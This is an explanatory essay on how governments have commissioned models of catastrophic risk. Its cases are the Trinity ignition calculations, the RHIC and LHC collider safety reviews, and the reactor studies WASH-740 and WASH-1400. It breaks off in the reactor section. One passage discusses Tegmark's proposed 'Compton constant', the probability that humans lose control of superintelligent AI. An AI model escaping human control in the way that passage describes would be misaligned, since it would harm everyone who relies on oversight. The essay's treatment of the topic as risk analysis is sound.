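# Government-funded expert modelling of catastrophic risks: the historical record and what it suggests for assessing AI risk

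## What is expert modelling of catastrophes, and why do governments pay for it?

Expert modelling of catastrophes uses physics, engineering, epidemiology and structured expert judgement to estimate how likely a disaster is, and how bad it would be, when there are too few past cases to base an estimate on them alone. Governments have paid for such work since the 1940s, on subjects including reactor meltdowns, nuclear war, pandemics, pathogen escapes from laboratories, terrorist attacks, asteroid impacts and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI).

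All of these are catastrophic risks, meaning possible events that would cause very large loss of life or lasting damage to society, whatever their probability. Existential risk is a narrower term, which US law defines as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A risk model is a set of scenarios leading from a hazard to a harm, with an estimate of how likely and how severe each is.

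Governments buy these models partly because nobody else has much reason to. Recchia and Belfield, two Cambridge risk researchers, point out that work against a global catastrophe benefits everyone in the world while the cost falls immediately on whoever pays, so each country is tempted to leave it to the others. They add that technical expertise on such problems tends to be outside government, so a ministry that has to license a reactor or plan for an epidemic often has to commission the analysis. In each of the cases that follow, a government paid for the model and a decision was pending. Selecting cases this way excludes much academic and insurance work, and it probably makes modelling look more influential than it usually is.

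### Why past frequencies are not enough

A motor insurer can count last year's crashes and expect a similar number next year. For a disaster that has never happened, the count is zero, which is consistent with very different levels of risk. Suppose a particular kind of catastrophe has not occurred in 80 years. The probability of that is 92% if the true annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and still 45% if it is 1 in 100. Nobody could tell from the record which chance is correct, but the probability of a disaster over the next century is roughly 10% in the first case and 63% in the second.

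The past may also be a poor guide to the future. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress ordered, concluded that even Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer only limited information about a conflict with modern weapons. Some events could not appear in any record because nobody would have survived to keep one. Beard, Rowe and Fox discuss this "anthropic shadow" in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...* (2020), a review of 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of existential hazard.

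When there are too few past catastrophes to count, a model estimates the risk from things that people can observe. One approach assumes that large events lie on the same statistical curve as small ones, so the death tolls of ordinary influenza pandemics can help estimate the risk of an extreme one. Another breaks an unprecedented event into a chain of steps that have precedents and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if a laboratory had a 1 in 500 chance each year of infecting a worker, and such an infection had a 1 in 20 chance of spreading outside, the chance of an outbreak would be 1 in 10,000 a year. Critics can then challenge each figure separately.

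Expert estimates of the same risk may not converge. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the danger from influenza experiments. Both used the same simple chain of steps, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The shared method narrowed the disagreement to a few inputs, but a minister who wanted a number would have learned very little from the results.

### Three questions and a worked example

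Most of the field uses the definition of risk from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). The paper reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. It defines risk as the full table of answers, where each row lists a scenario, its probability and its damage. The National Academies committee kept the three questions and added a time horizon, since "how likely" means little without a period.

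Many people prefer to express risk as a single figure, expected loss, which is the probability of an event per year multiplied by the damage it would do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, calls this the traditional definition of risk in its *Level 3 PRA Project*. Expected loss leaves out some information about a hazard, as two invented examples show.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
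|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one event in 50 years | 99.5% | 0.05% |

Both hazards have an expected loss of 10 deaths a year. Hazard A will strike about five times in 50 years, and officials will learn from each event whether their precautions work. Hazard B will almost certainly not occur in the working life of anyone responsible for it, but if it does, it will kill a million people. The estimate for Hazard B is also harder to check. If its true chance were ten times higher, the expected loss would be 100 deaths a year, and decades of observation would be very unlikely to reveal the mistake.

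Kaplan and Garrick therefore objected to the phrase "probability times consequence" and wrote "probability *and* consequence" instead. They proposed drawing a risk curve, which gives, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. The chance of 100 deaths or more is 1 in 10 a year for Hazard A and 1 in 100,000 for Hazard B. For 101 deaths or more, A's chance falls to zero while B's stays the same. The curves cross, so neither risk is simply the larger. An analyst can still rank the two by weighting the outcomes, and a treasury may need such a ranking to divide one budget among many hazards. Kaplan and Garrick allowed this but warned that it discards much of the information in the curves.

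They were also wary of asking whether a risk is "acceptable". They argued that people should accept a risk only for the sake of a benefit, and only if there is no cheaper or safer way to get that benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the risk thresholds that regulators like, which are preset levels of probability or harm above which an activity must change or stop. A threshold is easier to enforce than a comparison of all the options, but it cannot show whether a better option was available.

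Any list of scenarios may omit ones nobody has thought of, a complaint critics had made about the US government's 1975 reactor study. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the alternatives to reactors have unlisted scenarios too, and that an analyst can add an "other" category and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened so far. How much that helps depends on the length of the record. Thousands of years of combined reactor operation set a meaningful upper limit on that probability, while a few years of experience with a new technology set almost none.

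### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty about a disaster can come from chance or from ignorance, and a decision-maker should respond to them differently. The National Academies committee illustrated this with a detector for nuclear material. Engineers may know exactly how often the detector gives a false alarm, but nobody can predict whether it will give one today. This uncertainty, which comes from chance, is called aleatory. If the engineers have never tested the detector, they also face epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, because they don't know the false alarm rate.

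When uncertainty comes from ignorance, it can be worth doing research before deciding, if there is time. Research does not always narrow the range of estimates, since it may reveal a source of error that nobody had recognised. The main remedy for uncertainty due to chance is to change the equipment, for instance by installing a more reliable detector or a second, independent one.

The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is partly a matter of judgement. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to ignorance, because historical data are scarce and developers do not fully know how their systems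 work inside.

Kaplan and Garrick separated chance from ignorance by reserving "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. An analyst can then be 90% confident that accidents of a given size happen no more often than once in 10,000 years, where the 90% expresses ignorance and the once in 10,000 years expresses chance. On this view, it is a mistake to refuse to give a probability because the data are poor, since probability is meant to express that lack of knowledge. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds a practical argument in a discussion of AI and the *Challenger* space shuttle, holding that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

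That seems right, but Kaplan and Garrick went further and held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same estimate of a risk. In practice, experts with the same evidence disagree, as the influenza estimates show, and a government that consults only one of them will not find out by how much.

The analysis itself may also be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe given such a flaw, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The same possibility of error would barely change an estimate of 10%.

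### Kinds of model

Five kinds of model recur in the history of government commissions.

- **Physical bounds** use established laws of nature to show that an event cannot happen, or cannot exceed a certain size.
- **Event trees and fault trees** are branching diagrams of an accident: an event tree starts from an initial fault and follows each safety system as it works or fails, and a fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its possible causes.
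- **Epidemic simulations** pass an infection through an imagined population, with and without measures such as school closures.
- **Expert elicitation** is a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgements into probabilities.
- **Planning scenarios** describe a disaster in enough detail for officials to prepare for it, often at the level of a reasonable worst case, the most severe version that planners judge plausible enough to prepare for.

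These kinds of modelling overlap. Trees and simulations need inputs that nobody has measured, and the National Academies committee found that, for some nuclear risks, information from experts is often all that is available.

Planning scenarios need particular care because a "reasonable worst case" reflects a planner's judgement about what to prepare for, and the true worst case may be far worse. For example, Britain's last National Risk Register before COVID-19 put the toll from emerging infectious diseases at "up to 100 fatalities", according to an annex to *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021).

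### Who builds the model, and who checks it

A government can ask its own staff, a contractor, a national laboratory, an academy of sciences or a standing panel to model a catastrophe. The modeller's independence from the government increases roughly in that order.

In-house staff are quick and can see secret information. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (phase two, 2024) reports that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, updates its assessment of the risk of deterrence failing every day. But in-house staff can have conflicting roles. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which maintains the Pentagon's models of what nuclear explosions do, supports combat forces and also tests their systems, so it is both "aider" and "grader". Even an honest modeller can also give a misleading picture if the client asks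 too narrow a question. The agency's models concentrate on prompt effects such as blast and omit political, economic and social consequences, for which nobody had issued a requirement.

Contractors are outside the agency but may hope for its next contract. National laboratories have deeper expertise and longer relationships with their sponsors, and can become closely involved in a regulator's work. Staff of the Brookhaven and Sandia laboratories, for example, co-wrote the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. An academy is more separate from its sponsor. In the nuclear study, Congress ordered the work, the Department of Defense held the contract and an outside committee did the study. According to Johns Hopkins APL, a US research laboratory, the study grew from an outside proposal by Martin Hellman, a scholar who had long pressed for estimates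 of how likely deterrence is to fail. A standing panel has the further advantage that it keeps meeting, so its members can see whether an agency acted on their criticism.

Models should be reviewed independently, by people who neither built the model nor depend on its result. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), which British civil servants work under, separates the commissioner, the analyst, the assurer and the approver, and requires the analyst and the assurer to be independent of each other. How independent they must be depends on the stakes and the complexity, and the checks range from tests that the analysts lead themselves to an external audit. For extreme risks, Ord also wanted units inside departments, a chief risk officer over them, and an institute outside government that could raise its own funds, since a reviewer who relies on the client for money is only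 partly independent.

Secrecy limits how useful this modelling can be. The National Academies committee found that other agencies either did not know about the nuclear-risk tools at Strategic Command and the Department of Homeland Security or dismissed them, so the tools risked getting too little scrutiny and use.

### Four uses of a commissioned model

A government may want a model to help it set a rule. The NRC has drawn on risk models for its regulations on fire protection and on combustible gas in reactors.

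A government may want to find a weak point in a system. Assessments of nuclear plants have uncovered subtle vulnerabilities that operators then corrected, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. This is the least demanding use of a model, because its estimate of total risk can be wrong by a factor of ten and still help engineers find the right pump to replace.

Officials may also use a model to justify a decision they have already made. The best clue is whether they commissioned the model after the decision. If they did, the question is whether any result could have reversed it. Checking a draft rule against a model is good practice if officials are prepared to withdraw the rule. Even when the model came first, its influence is hard to prove, because law, budgets and politics also affect the decision.

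The last use of modelling is to calm or stir up public debate. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that their framework had proved able, "in the courtroom and elsewhere", to reduce confusion and controversy around public decisions. They gave no data to support this, and they worked as risk analysis consultants.

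## Can a calculation show that an experiment will not end the world?

Early in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a bomb might ignite the air. His calculations suggested that the heat of the explosion could make nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might cause more fusion until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. No experiment could settle the question safely, so they had to rely on calculation. The US Army funded the work and kept it secret, and the people checking the calculation were also designing the bomb.

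### Gains against losses

The fullest account is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it, so the three physicists estimated both rates.

To estimate the energy gained, they considered the reaction they feared most, the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed that nuclei react whenever they collide hard enough, and that every reaction releases as much energy as the most energetic of the likely outcomes. Energy is lost mainly through radiation from electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off radiation when a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of sustaining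 the reaction.

On these assumptions the losses exceed the gains at every temperature. The margin is very large at low temperatures and narrows to a factor of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. A bomb comes nowhere near that temperature, and a small pocket of very hot air would not be enough even if it did. The fast particles from each fusion travel about 57 metres before losing their energy, so a ball of air of roughly that radius would have to be hot throughout. Heating it would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and by the paper's estimate at most 1% would. In a larger fireball, escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy.

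"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used the size of a nucleus to set a generous physical upper limit on the unknown reaction rate, and found that the reaction could not sustain itself even at that limit. The paper still warned that some "less simple mode of burning" outside its model might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, re-examined the problem and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances. To make the oceans burn, they had to assume water with twenty times its actual content of deuterium, a heavy form of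 hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### Three in a million

LA-602 is dated August 1946, after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, so it is not an exact record of what the physicists had worked out when they went ahead. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but nobody seems to have published its text. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi, another of the project's physicists, that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions about Trinity had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. This comparison suited Teller, who wanted to build the hydrogen bomb.

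The famous figure of about three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. In her account, quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Compton would have stopped if the chance of destroying the earth had proved greater than that, and calculation put it slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces a passage in which Compton told her it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

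Bethe rejected the story in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 2000 the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked him again through an intermediary. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Bethe replied that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

Kent found nothing in LA-602 that could be used to derive a probability. But he infers that the quotation is genuine, because Compton lived until 1962 and never corrected Buck. If it is, the figure is best read as Compton's statement, made after the event, of how much risk he would tolerate. There is no known calculation behind it. It was not a strict limit, since it implies about 7,000 expected deaths when AI Impacts multiplies it by the world population of 1945. No known document from before Trinity sets any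 limit.

### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999 the US Department of Energy's Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together. Readers of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he mentioned another hypothetical danger, a "strangelet". This lump of matter, containing many of the particles called strange quarks, might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but questions about RHIC's safety still spread through the media, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

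Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report. All four came from outside the laboratory, but the Department of Energy, which funded it, also supported their research. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason for delay. Johnson notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that a delay could have benefited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

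The panel relied mainly on theory. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, revised in 2000) lists four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm. The lumps would also need a negative charge, since a positive one would repel ordinary nuclei. Finally, the collider would have to be able to make them, which the panel thought about as likely as making an ice cube in a furnace. One deliberately generous model predicted one dangerous strangelet in 10^46 collisions, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years.

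They also had evidence that did not depend on predicting how strange matter behaves. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei such as iron and have been striking the Moon's surface for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form.

The comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete because a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates moves fast and would probably break up before it could stop. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be almost stationary. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) addressed this difference by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions made strangelets, some would be slow, and gas clouds would sweep them up into new stars. A strangelet would then destroy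 its star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often such collisions could produce dangerous strangelets.

Both groups used these observations to set upper bounds on the chance of disaster over RHIC's planned ten-year run. The last column shows each bound multiplied by the six billion people then alive, following a calculation by Kent.

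| Evidence | Collisions assumed to be comparable with RHIC's | Upper bound | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, Case I | Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven machine | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, Case II | Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, Case III | Gold on iron, at the older machine's energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, Case IV | Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | None | No limit |
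| Stars (Dar and colleagues) | Heavy nuclei colliding in space, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

Case IV resembles the real experiment most closely, but on pessimistic assumptions about how strangelets form, it gives no assurance of safety. Jaffe and colleagues preferred Case I, because theory suggests that strangelets form more readily at lower energies and that iron nuclei are heavy enough to make them. The star argument also has a loophole: a strangelet might live long enough to stop in the ground at Brookhaven but decay long before a star could form around it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent found several such loopholes, though none of them weakened the theoretical case. The panel conceded that no purely empirical limit was fully satisfactory, but thought the assumptions needed to escape the limits were bizarre, and relied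 on theory instead.

### Who decides what is safe enough?

Kent objected mainly to how the physicists had described these numbers. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel gave bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 for Cases II and III, and said that these left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues called their own bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But if the true risk equalled their bound, RHIC would probably destroy the Earth within that time.

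A bound is an upper limit, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. But anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance has to be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the bound. For the star argument, this means accepting 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula, who co-wrote the CERN paper, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But expected deaths are a normal measure in safety regulation, and it is hard to see why the measure should stop applying when the number of people at risk is large.

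Kent also worked out what limit on extinction risk existing policy would imply. British radiation rules allowed a risk of about one in a million per year for accidents that would typically kill a handful of people. Applying the same standard to the whole world population gives a limit of about 10^-15 per year, or one in a million billion. Counting future generations lowers it to about 10^-22. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a much looser test, under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid is. Kent saw no reason why an existing risk should justify adding a new one.

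After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel withdrew the phrase about a comfortable margin, tightened its calculations and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. These changes did not affect the experiment. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the unrevised report.

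Kent proposed that society should agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate. Proposals for thresholds on AI risk have since revived the idea. Agreeing on limits in advance would not have settled the strangelet question, since the physicists disagreed about which bound to believe as well as how low it should be, but it would have prevented them from choosing a standard after seeing their results. Kent thanked CERN for financial support, which illustrates how hard it is to find a qualified physicist with no connection to the field.

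### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's management commissioned a safety report on its own machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), from a panel of outside experts, who published it in 2003. Management also commissioned an update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), before the machine started in 2008. Four of the update's five authors worked in CERN's theory division.

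They again argued mainly from a comparison with cosmic rays. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10^17 collisions over its planned life. Cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10^22 times, equal to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes, and have struck the Sun enough times to equal about a billion.

By then people were more worried about black holes. Wilczek had ruled them out on theoretical grounds in 1999, but later work in string theory undermined his assumptions, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes. The 2008 group expected any that formed to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process most physicists accept but nobody had observed directly.

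They therefore asked what would happen if that expectation were wrong. A stable black hole with an electric charge would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and cosmic rays would already have left billions of them there without visible effect. A neutral one made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth, so the Earth's survival would not show that neutral black holes are harmless. They therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop neutral black holes. In some versions of the theory, a black hole would take billions of years to harm the Earth. In the others it would grow quickly, but black holes made by cosmic rays would then have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

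This is a better design than a single chain of reasoning, because if one argument fails, the next can still hold. The group gave no probability and concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that one member, Michelangelo Mangano, went further in a talk at Oxford and spoke of probabilities below 10^-40.

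### When the argument itself may be wrong

Numbers that small invite the objection of Ord and colleagues, published in the year the LHC started, that the analysis itself may be wrong. If X is the disaster and A means "the argument is sound", a safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if A is true. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 1 in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported risk. It would hardly change if the reported risk were 1 in a trillion, because nearly all of it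 comes from the possibility of a flawed argument. Beyond a certain point, lowering the reported risk therefore makes almost no difference. Bethe's "simply impossible" means that P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound, is zero, but the contribution from a flawed argument remains.

To estimate how often such arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals. It implies that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be withdrawn if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also count about 30 steps in the star argument for RHIC. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would make the chance of at least one mistake about 0.3%. Biomedical papers are a weak guide to a physics argument that many specialists have checked, but expert physicists do make serious mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear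 test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the RHIC review had overlooked the anthropic shadow, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

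The weak point of the method is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. Using 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, as in their own example, makes the estimated risk ten times higher. A physicist could fairly reply that an error in a safety paper does not itself create a strangelet, so the risk might be minute even if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues thought that someone should have to argue for such a low value, and concluded that the 2008 report should not settle the question of the LHC's safety. They recommended independent recalculation and a "red team" whose job is to argue for the danger. Separate arguments of the kind used for black holes do answer their objection, because a disaster would then require several arguments to fail together. Calculating a smaller probability from a single argument would not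 have answered it.

### The "Compton constant"

In May 2025 Tegmark, by then a prominent campaigner on AI safety, asked AI companies to make a calculation like the one before Trinity. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that developers of superintelligent systems estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of such a system. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

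The name is a little unfortunate, since the number in Buck's account was a limit and no surviving calculation produced it. The proposal still has some merit, because a company that publishes an estimate has to state its assumptions, which others can then challenge.

AI risk assessment has no equivalent of the physics used at Los Alamos. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew the laws that govern how hot matter gains and loses energy, and where they lacked a measurement they could use the worst possible value. The collider physicists could also point to billions of years of similar collisions in nature. AI researchers have no accepted equations that connect a system's design and training to the chance that people lose control of it, and no natural record of minds more capable than ours. AI Impacts found no agreed method for calculating the risk, and quoted specialists whose estimates of the chance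 of catastrophe ranged from about 1% to near certainty.

The formula from Ord and colleagues applies here too, but it lowers a high estimate. If there were an even chance that the argument behind a 90% figure is flawed, and the risk were 10% in that case, the overall probability would be 50%. This is far too high to ignore, and it rests almost entirely on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* at least worked within institutions that had the authority to assess their warning, even though those institutions failed. No institution had the authority to assess such warnings about AI in 2023.

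Some mathematicians are now trying to supply the missing theory. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman announced in September 2026 after winning a Fields Medal. Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably improve safety far more than a better theoretical foundation would, especially in the short term.

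## How did reactor studies put a number on a meltdown?

The physicists at Los Alamos used an upper limit to show that a bomb could not ignite the air. The first official American study of reactor accidents also calculated an upper limit, but the result was alarming, because a power reactor holds enough radioactive material to kill thousands of people and no law of physics guarantees that the material will stay inside.

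### The 1957 Brookhaven study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built America's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1957 Congress was considering whether the government should help insure reactor owners, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC how much damage an accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the analysis. Engineers usually refer to the AEC's report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, by its number, WASH-740.

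No commercial nuclear plant was running in the United States yet, so the analysts imagined a typical one, producing 500 megawatts of heat. In their worst case, the reactor suddenly loses its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building, the sealed shell around the reactor, fail. Half the core escapes into the air as fine particles, in the most harmful weather. The analysts estimated that this would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

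The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had not worked out how half a reactor core could get into the air and had no method for calculating how likely that was, so it polled experts. It put the chance at around one in a million for each year a reactor operates. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, quotes the AEC's admission that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

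Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957. The act capped liability for a reactor accident at $560 million, which was 8% of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor and the government would add $500 million, although Congress could vote to pay more. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million "rather arbitrarily" because he did not want to offer the industry unlimited coverage. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit, arguing that nobody could reliably estimate the possible damage.

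So the study did not determine the size of the cap, and the argument for insurance might have succeeded without it. General Electric had told the Joint Committee that it would stop work on a reactor near Chicago unless Congress acted. Walker and Wellock judge that Congress passed the act largely to promote nuclear power, although it also protected accident victims.

### The revision of 1964 and 1965

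WASH-740 gave opponents of nuclear power an official figure to quote. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked the AEC to update it, presumably hoping for a more reassuring estimate. But reactors had become larger since 1957 and so contained more radioactive material. Brookhaven now estimated that the worst accident could cause up to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

To put these figures in context, the AEC tried to estimate how likely such an accident was. Wellock recounts that a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, concluded from the few operating records available that a reactor would suffer a major accident at most once every 500 years. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow up to two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which combined failure data with judgement, put the chance of a major accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per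 reactor-year.

Estimates from the two methods differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the AEC's regulatory staff concluded that they were useless. The agency had a frightening worst case but no credible probability for it. It did not release the results until 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue.

### Why the AEC wanted probabilities

Until 1966 the AEC could argue that the containment building would hold back the radioactivity even if everything else failed. Then experts reviewing two large new reactors realised that a melted core might burn through the steel vessel around it and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the AEC could no longer claim a severe accident was harmless. It therefore needed a way to show that one was very unlikely.

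Other agencies and the courts added to the pressure. The AEC left the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements because it judged their probability to be about 1 in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted that estimate supported by more than judgement, and in 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards. Senator Mike Gravel had also asked for the unpublished revision. The AEC refused to release it but promised a new study instead.

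Some of its leaders had a simpler motive. According to a staff member's notebook that Wellock draws on, the general manager hoped the new study would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey, who was more nervous, wanted convincing probabilities before anyone calculated consequences, and joked that he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of a single life.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to direct the work part-time. Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. About 60 people took part, most of them from contractors, national laboratories and universities. By the time the final report, *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), came out in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had replaced the AEC as regulator and sponsor. The report gives the cost as about $4 million over three years, while a short official history, the NRC's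 *The Reactor Safety Study*, gives it as $3 million.

According to the study itself, Rasmussen reported directly to the commissioners, who gave him money and a general charter but no other direction. Wellock describes a less independent study, in which Ramey intervened in staff assignments and many details, and added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones. In September 1973, almost a year before the draft appeared, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. However, the team sent its draft to critics as well as to industry, and published its replies to about 90 letters of comment.

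### From a fault to a melted core

Rasmussen's team developed a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). It breaks an accident into component failures, assigns each a probability and combines the probabilities. The team applied it to two plants that were about to start operating: Surry 1, a pressurised-water reactor, and Peach Bottom 2, a boiling-water reactor.

They began by asking what could release a large amount of radioactivity, and concluded that the fuel would have to melt. Fuel can melt even after a reactor is shut down, because the radioactive material in it goes on producing heat for a long time. A meltdown therefore requires an initiating event that disturbs the reactor, followed by a failure to shut it down or cool it. One such event is a break in the cooling system. For Surry, the team put the chance of a large break (wider than six inches) at about 1 in 10,000 per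 reactor-year, and of a small one (between half an inch and two inches) at 1 in 1,000. Other disturbances, such as a loss of power from the grid, force a shutdown about ten times a year.

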